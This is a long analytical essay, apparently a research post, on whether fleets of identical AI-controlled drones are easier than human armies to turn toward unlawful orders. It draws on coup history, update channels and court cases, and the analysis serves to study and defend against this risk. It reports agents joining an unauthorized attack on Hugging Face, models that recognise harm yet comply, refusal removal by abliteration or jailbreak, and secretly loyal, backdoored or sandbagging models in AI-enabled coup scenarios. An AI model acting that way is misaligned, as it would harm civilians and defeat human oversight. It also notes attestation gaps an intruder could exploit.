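The military's arguments are strong for lawful requests, but they don't support a model that would fire on the crowd. Although the president in the example is elected, the order breaks laws made by an elected legislature, and soldiers have a duty to disobey it. "All lawful uses" doesn't cover such an order either, so a government could demand a model that answered every legitimate question and still refused clearly unlawful orders. However, the clause leaves open who decides what is lawful. If the person giving the order decides, the clause would not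 limit what that person could order.

### Refusing a topic and refusing an order

A model can refuse to discuss violence based only on the subject of a request, but to refuse an unlawful order it has to take account of the situation. The order "Destroy the boat" may be lawful when the boat is attacking a harbor and a crime when its crew has surrendered. A model can therefore be very good at one kind of refusal and very bad at the other.

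Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* describes a post from soon after the Pentagon opened its own chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini. The post appeared to show a user asking the chatbot about a commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. In it, the chatbot replied that the order was illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it. An anonymous military source tried a similar question and got a similar answer.

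The chatbot was asked only for a legal opinion. The same model might identify an order as unlawful and still carry it out, much as Zhao and colleagues found that models can represent a request as harmful and still comply. But the example does show that a model can answer a question about missiles without refusing, and can apply the law of war to a simple case as a good military lawyer would.

EdgeRunner's test can't measure refusals of unlawful orders, because every question in it is legitimate. A model that obeyed every order could get a perfect score. Vals AI's test comes closer, because its scenes included people who are unlawful to attack, such as medics and surrendering soldiers. But it did not specifically evaluate whether the models followed the law of war, and it counted marking any target, lawful or not, as a sign of weak safeguards. The *WARBENCH* results are another reason not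 to treat a high refusal rate as evidence that a model would disobey an unlawful order.

A direct test would pair each lawful order with an unlawful one that was otherwise as similar as possible, and measure the difference between the two refusal rates. GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' legitimate questions. If it refused lawful orders at the same rate, the difference would be only 4.8 percentage points even if it refused every unlawful order. The test would also have to make the model act, for example by giving it control of a simulated weapon, because asking for its opinion would measure only whether it knew the law.

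Such a test would also help show whether a supplier can remove one kind of refusal and keep the other. EdgeRunner's edits reduced refusals of military and non-military requests together, and there is evidence that different kinds of refusal share a common core. If refusals of unlawful orders share it too, an edit meant to make a model answer questions about explosives might also make it more willing to fire on the crowd. A test made up only of legitimate questions would still record the edit as an improvement.

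## Is a fleet of identical machines easier to turn than an army of people?

Drones could be a weaker protection against unlawful orders than soldiers, even if their model passed such a test perfectly and every drone carried out lawful orders and refused unlawful ones until somebody altered the model. No army could match that record, since some soldiers obey orders they know to be unlawful. But a president who needs many units at once cares about how many refuse on the same occasion, and that depends on whether units stop refusing one at a time or all together.

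### Failing separately and failing together

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. If two soldiers each have a 20% chance of refusing an order and decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second soldier always copies the first, the chance that both refuse is 20%.

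In a common-mode failure, one cause affects every unit. Treating it as a set of independent failures can make the estimated risk absurdly low. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 5% chance of losing its refusals. If the losses were independent, the chance of 90 or more drones losing them would be less than 1 in 10^100. If one software update removes refusals from either every drone or none, the chance is 5%. The textbook chapter *Common cause failures* warns that ordinary reliability calculations may "dangerously underestimate risk" when identical parts share a cause of failure.

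*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight US Air Force F-22 fighter jets whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Each plane had its own computers and pilot, but all eight ran the same software and met the same condition.

Scharre expected the same of autonomous weapons. A software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every other weapon of its type, so a military should consider the damage they could all do at once. Even if machines failed less often than people, a fleet that failed together could kill many civilians, attack its own side or escalate a crisis. One person's mistake can also be deadly, but people are "idiosyncratic", so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

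This contrast is plausible for mistakes, which Scharre was writing about, but it may not hold for refusals. Armies work hard to make soldiers respond to orders in the same way, so soldiers who make different mistakes could still obey the same orders.

Computer security experts had made a similar argument about ordinary computers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned against relying on a single operating system at a time when, by one estimate, Microsoft Windows had more than 97% of the market. Self-spreading programs such as the Slammer worm moved quickly because the next machine's software was largely predictable. Spare computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that reaches every machine with the same flaw. To limit such attacks, Geer and colleagues recommended using different kinds of machine, as farmers plant more than one crop.

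The trade association that published their paper had argued against Microsoft during its antitrust case, but the distinction between spare machines and different machines doesn't depend on that dispute. Machines can also fail together without an attacker, as they did in 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Even different machines can share failures. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* found that separately written programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

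### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A president gives an unlawful order that needs at least 90 of 100 units, such as closing off a capital city. Each soldier independently refuses with a probability of 20%. The order succeeds if no more than ten soldiers refuse, and the probability that exactly k refuse is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

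Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k soldiers out of 100. Adding P(0) through P(10) gives 0.0057, so the order succeeds about 0.6% of the time. The chance is this low because 20 soldiers refuse on average, and the order fails if more than ten do.

Now suppose 100 identical drones replace the soldiers. They all refuse the order unless someone alters their model, and then they all obey. If the chance of alteration is 5%, the order succeeds 5% of the time, about nine times as often as with the soldiers, even though each drone refuses 95% of the time and each soldier only 20%.

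More units widen the gap. If the order needed 900 of 1,000 units, the soldiers' figure would fall to almost zero, because a large group strays less from its average, while the drones' figure would still be 5%.

The result depends heavily on the soldiers' independence, however. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something makes the whole army obey together, such as a convincing lie about an enemy attack, and that otherwise the soldiers decide independently as before. For 100 units, the order then succeeds with a probability of

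0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.105

That is 10.5%, about twice the figure for the drones, so the army is now easier to turn. The two would be equal if the soldiers had a 4.5% chance of obeying together. For an order of this size, the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is more likely that something sways the soldiers together or that someone alters the machines.

The number of units that the order needs matters just as much. The table gives the chance of success for orders of four sizes:

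| Units needed out of 100 | Soldiers decide independently | 10% chance that all soldiers obey together | 10% chance that all soldiers refuse together | Identical drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.6% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 87 | 4.7% | 14.2% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 80 | 56% | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 90% | 5% |

If soldiers decide independently, the drones are the safer choice whenever the order needs 86 units or fewer. If it needs only ten, enough soldiers will almost always obey, while the drones still refuse 95% of the time. If soldiers decide as a group instead, an order that needs nearly all of them is more likely to succeed, and one that needs only a few is more likely to fail.

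The example of the peaceful crowd is weakened because ten soldiers with rifles can kill a great many people, and a president who has a thousand to choose from can probably find ten who will obey. The hypothetical assassination of a political rival needs only one commando team. Individual conscience protects much better against plans that need most of an army to keep cooperating, such as holding a country by force for months, so the argument that a fleet is easier to turn than an army is strongest for those plans.

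The calculation leaves out at least one advantage of people, since soldiers who refuse may also try to stop those who obey. It also treats the 5% chance of alteration as fixed. If the president controls the fleet's updates, that chance could be close to 100%, and the drones would then be no safer than the soldiers, whatever the size of the order.

### Coups and the habit of watching others

The best evidence on whether soldiers decide independently comes from military coups, in which officers must quickly choose whom to obey. In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh concludes that neither strength, as in a battle, nor popularity, as in an election, decides who wins a coup.

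Singh describes coups as coordination games. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes the definition: "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. They chose the side that looked more likely to win, partly out of self-interest and partly out of responsibility for their soldiers.

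This explains why plotters so often seize a radio or television station. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh said that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable". If every commander hears that the plotters have already won, each expects the others to give in and may give in too, so a false claim of victory can become true. A broadcast can also help stop a coup. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose one, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

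An order to fire on a crowd creates similar incentives. A soldier who refuses alone may face a court-martial, while one who obeys when most refuse may later stand trial for murder. Each soldier therefore wants to do what the others do, so everyone obeying and everyone refusing are both stable outcomes.

When soldiers' decisions to refuse depend on one another, changing one soldier can make a whole army obey. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, one of 100 soldiers will refuse alone, a second will refuse if one other has, a third if two others have, and so on. The first refusal sets off the second, and eventually all 100 refuse. If the first soldier is replaced with one who waits for somebody else to refuse first, all 100 obey, even though the other 99 are unchanged. Such an army has a single point of failure, much as a fleet of drones does.

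Real armies are probably less extreme. Orbach points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and argues that ideology matters more than Singh allows. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt, and the army's senior leaders were divided about it until Emperor Hirohito ordered them to put it down. After that, nobody important would support the rebels. The case is evidence against Singh on ideology, but it doesn't suggest that soldiers decide independently, because their shared reverence for the emperor turned the whole army.

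The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* gives a better example of individual loyalty. During a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, the plotters controlled the messages that reached the army. Under Singh's theory, this should have helped them considerably, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders, including the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building. The troops never stormed the building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

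Many accounts credit the coup's failure to soldiers who disobeyed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* reports that the coup ended when the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to attack the White House. In The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), the journalist Alexander Golts retells the account of Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops. Grachev said that he and all his deputies refused an order to arrest Yeltsin, and that he then telephoned Alpha's commander, who agreed not to carry it out either.

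*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) gives a less flattering account, reporting that Grachev attended two planning sessions for the coup, on August 5 and August 16. There is no evidence that any general refused the orders that brought the tanks into the city. When commanders met to plan an attack on the White House, Grachev thought the idea dubious but, as he later testified, kept his opinion to himself. Meanwhile, he and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack. The order never came, because Yazov called off the assault after hearing how large the crowds around the building were.

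Grachev and Shaposhnikov had good reason to exaggerate their defiance afterwards. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* notes that Shaposhnikov became defense minister within days, with Grachev as chief deputy. But the accounts agree that commanders were reluctant to use force and paid close attention to what the others would do. If Grachev's story about the telephone call is true, one commander's refusal helped lead another to refuse.

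The officers' reluctance also had shared causes. Soviet troops had shot peaceful demonstrators in Novocherkassk in 1962, and between 1988 and 1990 the government used the army against nationalist movements in the Caucasus and the Baltic republics. After violence in Tbilisi in 1989, the general who had carried out the Kremlin's order took the blame. Golts argues that officers in 1991 expected the same treatment, especially as the plotters would not put their orders in writing. He also argues that Grachev mainly wanted to end up on the winning side. Much the same army had obeyed a few years earlier, so a change in circumstances seems to have made many officers less willing at the same time.

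Uncertainty also helped to stop the coup. By Singh's account, as Orbach summarizes it, Yeltsin's side spread false reports that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and canceled the attack. They could find out only by giving the order and risking a humiliating failure. A president who could test the order on a private copy of the drones' model would not face that risk.

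### Beijing, 1989

Two years earlier, a Chinese general had balked at a similar order, with a very different result. On May 18, 1989, during the student protests in Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian left the hospital where doctors were treating him for kidney stones for a meeting at the regional headquarters. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force stationed near Beijing. His superiors told him to bring 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armored vehicles to the capital by May 20 to enforce martial law.

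Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a transcript of Xu's 1990 court-martial. Xu told the judges that he had called the protests a political matter that needed a political solution. He said the sides are clear in battle, but in Beijing good and bad people were mixed together. He admitted warning that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". When his superiors insisted that he pass the order on, he answered, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

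They dismissed him within hours. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) describes how Xu telephoned the order to his headquarters despite his objections. The next day, fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all, and he began issuing instructions. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided to remove him the night before. The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him. Residents blocked its first attempt to enter the city on May 20, but on the night of June 3 it fought its way to the square, killing hundreds of civilians or more.

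Xu is probably the best-known example of a Chinese officer refusing an order on grounds of conscience, but he denied having refused. He told the court that his unit should carry out the order and that he personally was unwilling to take part. Torigian notes that a defendant had every reason to play down his disobedience, but Xu's account fits his conduct, since he did pass the order on. His refusal therefore removed only him, and his replacement could still use the 15,000 soldiers.

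A chain of command, then, greatly reduces the number of separate decisions to obey that a president needs. When an army of 100,000 soldiers is ordered into a city, a few dozen senior officers decide first whether to comply, and their superiors can replace any who hesitate. Everyone below them receives an order that their commanders have already accepted, which makes it harder to refuse.

Fear can have the same effect. Torigian thinks Yang punished Xu partly to make an example of him and partly so that he could not waver again at a more critical moment. Opposition to using force was widespread, and seven retired generals and two retired marshals wrote letters calling for a peaceful solution. But open resistance would have brought worse punishment and could have implicated other people. Loyalty mattered too, because that generation felt that the Communist Party gave their lives meaning and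 saw Deng Xiaoping as its natural leader. Hundreds of officers could have doubted privately and still obeyed for the same few reasons.

Governments can also select for obedience long before they need it. China's current leader, Xi Jinping, has repeatedly purged senior officers and demands the party's "absolute leadership" over the army. Even partial selection can matter. In the illustrative army of independent soldiers, an order needing 90 of them would succeed 58% of the time instead of 0.6% if each soldier's chance of refusing fell from 20% to 10%.

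Xu's hesitation still had some effect. News of it reached the students immediately, and leaflets in the square called him a hero of democracy. His prosecutors complained that he had interfered with the deployment and encouraged the protesters. A human refusal can warn others even when it stops nothing, but a technician who removes refusals from a fleet of drones may leave no sign of it until they fire.

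These two cases can't show how likely an army is to obey together, because both became famous when somebody hesitated, and historians rarely write about the many orders that soldiers simply carried out. For the largest order, the illustrative army would be safer than the drones only if that chance were below 4.5%. Judging by these cases, a chance that low looks hard to defend for a government with a firm grip on its officers. It is more believable for a divided leadership like the one in Moscow, whose officers doubted that it would last the week.

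### How identical are identical machines?

Copies of the same model can act differently because of different inputs and random choices, so the assumption that a fleet behaves as one unit also needs testing. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped helping with Vals AI's simulated strikes in only one run.

In a larger example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an unauthorized attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody had ordered them to attack anything. They reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR. Most of the agents were probably copies of one model, since Greenblatt's summary (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to a second model.

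Although 700 copies took part, the other 500 did not necessarily refuse. At the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents then active in the group were taking part, so many of the others may not have been running at the time. At least one did decide to stay out. A passage quoted in an online discussion of the report shows that agent concluding that the activity was malicious. This case shows that copies can disagree, but not that they often do.

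Differences between copies would have to be large to stop even the orders that need most of the fleet. Suppose a technician alters the illustrative fleet imperfectly, so that each of the 100 drones still has an independent 5% chance of refusing. An order that needs 90 drones would then succeed 99% of the time. If each drone had a 20% chance of refusing, the same order would succeed only 0.6% of the time, as with the independent soldiers. An order that needs ten drones would succeed in either case.

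The copies would also have to refuse independently of one another, and a refusal rate from an ordinary test doesn't show whether they do. If a model refuses 20% of test questions, a fifth of its copies might refuse any given order, or every copy might refuse the same fifth of orders. Only the first case would resemble an army of individuals, because in the second the whole fleet would obey most orders and a controller could reword the rest.

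Copies behave differently mainly because they have seen and been told different things, and the controller decides much of that. The controller can give every drone the same instructions, clear its memory and repeat the order to any that refuse. Soldiers differ because of families, religions and hometowns that the army did not choose. An army can reduce those differences through selection, training and fear, but that takes years and the cooperation of many people, some of whom may object.

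## Who can change every unit at once, and how far does a change reach?

Because the drones share their weights, one change would work on all thousand of them, but somebody still has to deliver it. How far and how fast it spreads depends on where the model runs and who controls the updates.

### Where the model runs

A fleet of drones can share a single model on a server, which receives their camera images over a network and sends back instructions. Anyone who replaces that model changes what every connected drone does from its next request onwards, without sending the drones new software, and can reverse the change just as quickly. The change doesn't affect a drone that has lost its connection, but that drone has no model to use unless it carries a backup.

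Alternatively, each drone can store its own copy, and one office can send new weights to all of them. The time this takes depends on file size. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending it to one drone over a one-megabit-per-second radio link would take almost 36 hours. The file that removed a Llama 3 model's safety training was under 100 megabytes and would take less than 14 minutes over the same link. Over a fast wired network at a base, even the full model would arrive in a few minutes.

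Other drones may rarely connect at all. Those in storage or on ships might run whatever version they had when a technician last serviced them. A change would have to pass through many people to reach them, and an edit made for one version might not work on another, but a repair would reach them just as slowly.

| Arrangement | How far a change travels | Rough speed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
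| All units call one served model | Every connected unit | Seconds | Lost connections |
| Each unit stores a copy, and one office updates them all | Every unit that is online or returns to base | Minutes to days | File size, network speed and any testing before release |
| Disconnected units run mixed versions | Only units that a technician services | Weeks or months | Physical access, and the need to adapt the change to each version |

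A partial change can still be dangerous. If it reached only 700 of the thousand drones, an order that needed ten would succeed.

### What "cloud-only" settles

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board. It also says it keeps full control of the safeguards around the model. On those terms, a Pentagon technician could edit the weights only with OpenAI's help or by breaking into its systems, but a single change by OpenAI could affect every military user at once.

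Running a model in the cloud may not keep it as far from weapons as OpenAI suggests. Transformer quotes reporting in The Atlantic that Anthropic sees the line between cloud and device as "less a wall and more of a gradient". It also describes drones, of a kind already used in Ukraine, in which a small on-board vision model judges whether something is a target and everything else happens in the cloud. In a fleet like this, a change to the cloud model could alter the targets given to every drone. Cutting the connection might come too late, because a drone that already had its target could finish the attack alone.

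Cloud hosting also doesn't determine who controls a model. The Pentagon, for example, got Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model after handing it over, and could not see what users typed. A monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic could change the model only by supplying a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before approving.

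Suppliers that both put their models in the cloud can have very different power over them. OpenAI says it can change its safeguards while the military is using the model, but Anthropic could influence Claude Gov only through the training it did before each delivery.

### A faulty update that reached 8.5 million machines

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a well-measured example of how far one update can reach. CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives files specifying which threats to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), at 04:09 UTC on July 19 the company released a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

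By then the file had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is an average of nearly 110,000 devices a minute.

Recovery took much longer, partly because a crashed computer can't simply download a corrected file. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help and published instructions for manual repairs. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows computers online with its software was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

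The change did not affect computers that were offline during those 78 minutes, Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers with a sufficiently old version of the software. This suggests that being offline and running different software limit how far a change reaches.

Customers could choose to keep some computers one or two versions behind in case a new release was faulty. But that choice did not cover urgent updates, and CrowdStrike sent the faulty file through the separate channel for those. CrowdStrike's automatic check should have caught the error but had a bug. A military could make the same mistake if it tested new weights for months but let one office rewrite the drones' standing instructions overnight.

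The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence of how quickly an update can spread, but it probably makes detection and repair look easier than they would be with armed drones. Crashing computers reveal a fault immediately, whereas a drone without refusals behaves normally until somebody gives it an unlawful order. CrowdStrike also wanted to withdraw its file, but a president who had ordered the change would not. A ten-day recovery would also be too slow to protect a crowd, since the shooting might last only minutes.

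It may also exaggerate the speed, because office computers are usually online, while drones may spend weeks in storage and a military may test each update before installing it. Armed forces publish little about how they update autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell which of the three arrangements is most common.

### Who could make the change

Removing refusals takes the same technical steps whoever does it, but the access and authority of the people involved differ.

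| Controller | Weight edit or retraining | Input | Would it count as an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Yes, before delivery, and afterwards if it runs the model or sends new versions | Yes, if it writes the standing instructions | Not if the customer asked for the change, but yes if the supplier hid it |
| Military command | Yes, if it holds the weights; otherwise only if the supplier offers retraining | Yes | Usually not |
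| Political leader | Only through the supplier or the military | Yes, through the chain of command | It depends on the law and on who interprets it |
| Insider | Yes, if the job gives access to the weights | Often | Yes, unless a superior authorized it |
| Intruder | Only after breaking into the place that stores or distributes the weights | Yes, through any channel that the units read | Yes |

A military command that holds a model's weights can edit the model without hacking it. The command has the authority to configure its own equipment, and it may have good reasons to reduce refusals, such as getting answers about explosives. EdgeRunner applied abliteration to its own military model as product research, but the same edit would be sabotage if an intruder made it.

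If the supplier keeps the weights, the command is mostly limited to writing orders and standing instructions. Even a customer that receives a finished model may depend on the supplier to change it. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) noted that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to adapt Claude for military use. The evidence on weight edits suggests that an organization with direct access to the weights could do much of this work itself. However, access to a model through a partner's platform doesn't necessarily include access to the weights.

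Political leaders rarely change the software themselves, but they can pressure the people who do. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened to exclude the company as a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. The dispute was about contract terms rather than trained refusals, but a government could try the same threat to make a supplier retrain a model.

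Removing refusals at the president's demand could be lawful even if the order that came afterwards was not, and the engineers who did the work might never learn what that order was. They could still refuse, but the president would need to persuade or replace only a few engineers instead of a thousand soldiers.

An insider's reach depends on their job. Someone who maintains the standing instructions can add a jailbreak but can't edit the weights, while someone who prepares updates may be able to do both. An intruder usually starts with access to inputs, but one who took over the update server would have almost as much power as the office that runs it.

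### Forces loyal to one leader

A fleet could also obey one person without anyone removing its refusals. Forethought, a research organization, described how this might happen in its April 2025 analysis of AI-enabled coups.

In one scenario, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't make clear which comes first when they conflict. Every copy has this flaw from delivery, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

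Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will press for them to follow the law. But it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. Heads of state have authority over armies, so a demand for obedience can sound reasonable. Specifying what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis is also hard when officials disagree about what the law requires. And during a war, militaries could rush the robots into service before anyone had settled the matter.

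Forethought's other main concern is secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve everyone properly but will help one hidden person seize power. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until the company's models were running military equipment.

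A secretly loyal drone could pass any test of refusals that didn't involve the person it secretly obeys. It would refuse the president's order to fire on a crowd but obey the same order from the company's chief executive. Qi and colleagues created a crude version of this when they planted a hidden trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Secret loyalty on this scale remains hypothetical. Forethought judged in 2025 that hiding it in a prominent model would be very difficult, because it would take many skilled people and somebody would probably notice. It expected the danger to grow as AI took over more AI research and fewer people were needed. In its coup scenarios, Forethought also assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy and hacking, and in most of them that armies will deploy autonomous weapons widely.

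The plotters might not need the whole fleet. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. An intruder might therefore take over some drones and disable the rest. Buying different kinds of drone might not prevent this. If one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software, a few shared flaws could let an intruder into them all.

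### The same channel can add refusals

An update can also teach every drone to refuse something it used to do. If a president had removed the fleet's refusals, a new government could restore them in all thousand drones within days, far faster than anyone could reform an army. A supplier that disapproved of a war might also be able to use an update to stop a fleet from fighting it.

Refusals can also spread to new users by accident. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nothing suggests that Anthropic intended the refusals to harm the agency, and the company worked to fix the problem. But a commander who had the same problem during a battle might not have time to wait for a fix.

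Hidden resistance would be worse for a commander than open refusal. Forethought warns that a model secretly loyal to one person or group could deliberately do poor work for everyone else.

A commander can send a soldier instead if one drone openly refuses to search a building. But if all thousand drones quietly search less carefully, the commander may not know anything is wrong, and sending another drone with the same weights won't help.

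### The case against Anthropic

In 2026, the US government argued in court that a supplier's influence over its own model was a security risk. In March, after the dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

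A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. That would be a serious danger if Anthropic ran the model for the military, but the company gave evidence that it could not access Claude Gov after delivery. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in a case involving a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reasonable basis to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and noted that many defense suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing its views on AI.

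On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges held, two to one, that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it, even without a bad motive. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

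MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who reasoned for the majority that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop hostile or deceptive acts, such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to stop a US company from openly building safety restrictions into its products.

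The two courts seem to disagree about both Anthropic's power and the law. Lin accepted that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon, while Katsas wrote that it could do so through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic could not change a model the Pentagon already had but could train the next one to refuse more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim about changes after delivery, and that the appeals court relied on Anthropic's training of the model and the possibility of future updates.

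The majority was right that a supplier can influence every copy without a secret connection to any of them, because its choices are built into the weights. But that is true of every supplier, including one that trains its model to refuse nothing. If the Pentagon replaces Anthropic, it gets a model shaped by another company's choices, which may suit it better but are no easier to inspect.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In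 the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the law the appeals court considered, while Lin's ruling blocks the designation under the other law.

Neither case was about a machine that refused an unlawful order. Katsas, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), referred to functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". Firing on a peaceful crowd should not be one of them, but the word "deems" leaves much of that judgment to the Pentagon. If the ruling stands, a supplier that, without the Pentagon's agreement, trains a military model to refuse unlawful orders risks exclusion, even if it does so openly.

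## What could stop one change from removing the check everywhere?

The technician's update works because every drone accepts whatever the update office sends. The most direct remedy would be to train a model so that nobody can remove its refusals, but this is not yet dependable. Most other remedies control which weights a drone will run, who can approve them, or what the drone can do when its model does not refuse to fire.

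### Checking which model a drone is running

A computer can reduce a file of any size to a short code called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter the weights and keep the same hash. An approving office can therefore test a model, compute its hash and sign the hash with a secret key. Each drone stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, and loads only weights with a valid signature. The technician can still edit the weights, but would need the secret key to make any drone load the edited version.

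An attacker who controlled a drone's operating system could switch this check off, so the check needs protected hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that even the operating system cannot read. The processor can also send an outsider a signed report of the software it started with. This is called remote attestation.

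*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to language models. Its design hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result, so later checks add little overhead. It also produces a signed record that ties each output to the model, the input and the system prompt. Including the system prompt also helps an inspector catch a jailbreak placed there.

A small drone may not have the computing power to recheck a whole model during a mission. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a method in which protected hardware instead checks a few randomly chosen layers at intervals. If someone has altered one layer of a 32-layer model and the hardware checks four layers each time, the alteration has a 28/32 chance of escaping one check and about a 7% chance (0.875²⁰) of escaping 20. However, the method checks for a watermark meant to protect the developer's intellectual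 property, so a military would first have to confirm that an edit as small as abliteration disturbs the watermark.

Hardware checks can also fail to show which model is controlling a device. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that some systems attest how a device started up but not which model it loaded, and that users still have to trust the chip maker, the verifier and whoever manages the keys. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) adds that ordinary attestation shows what is installed on a device, but not what the device later computes. A drone could therefore pass such a check with the approved model installed while taking its firing commands from another program.

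Used well, signatures and hardware checks would stop an intruder or a lone insider from editing or retraining the model. They wouldn't stop a jailbreak sent as an order, or anyone who holds the signing key. They also protect whatever model the office signed, even one that its supplier delivered with minimal refusals.

### Requiring several institutions to approve

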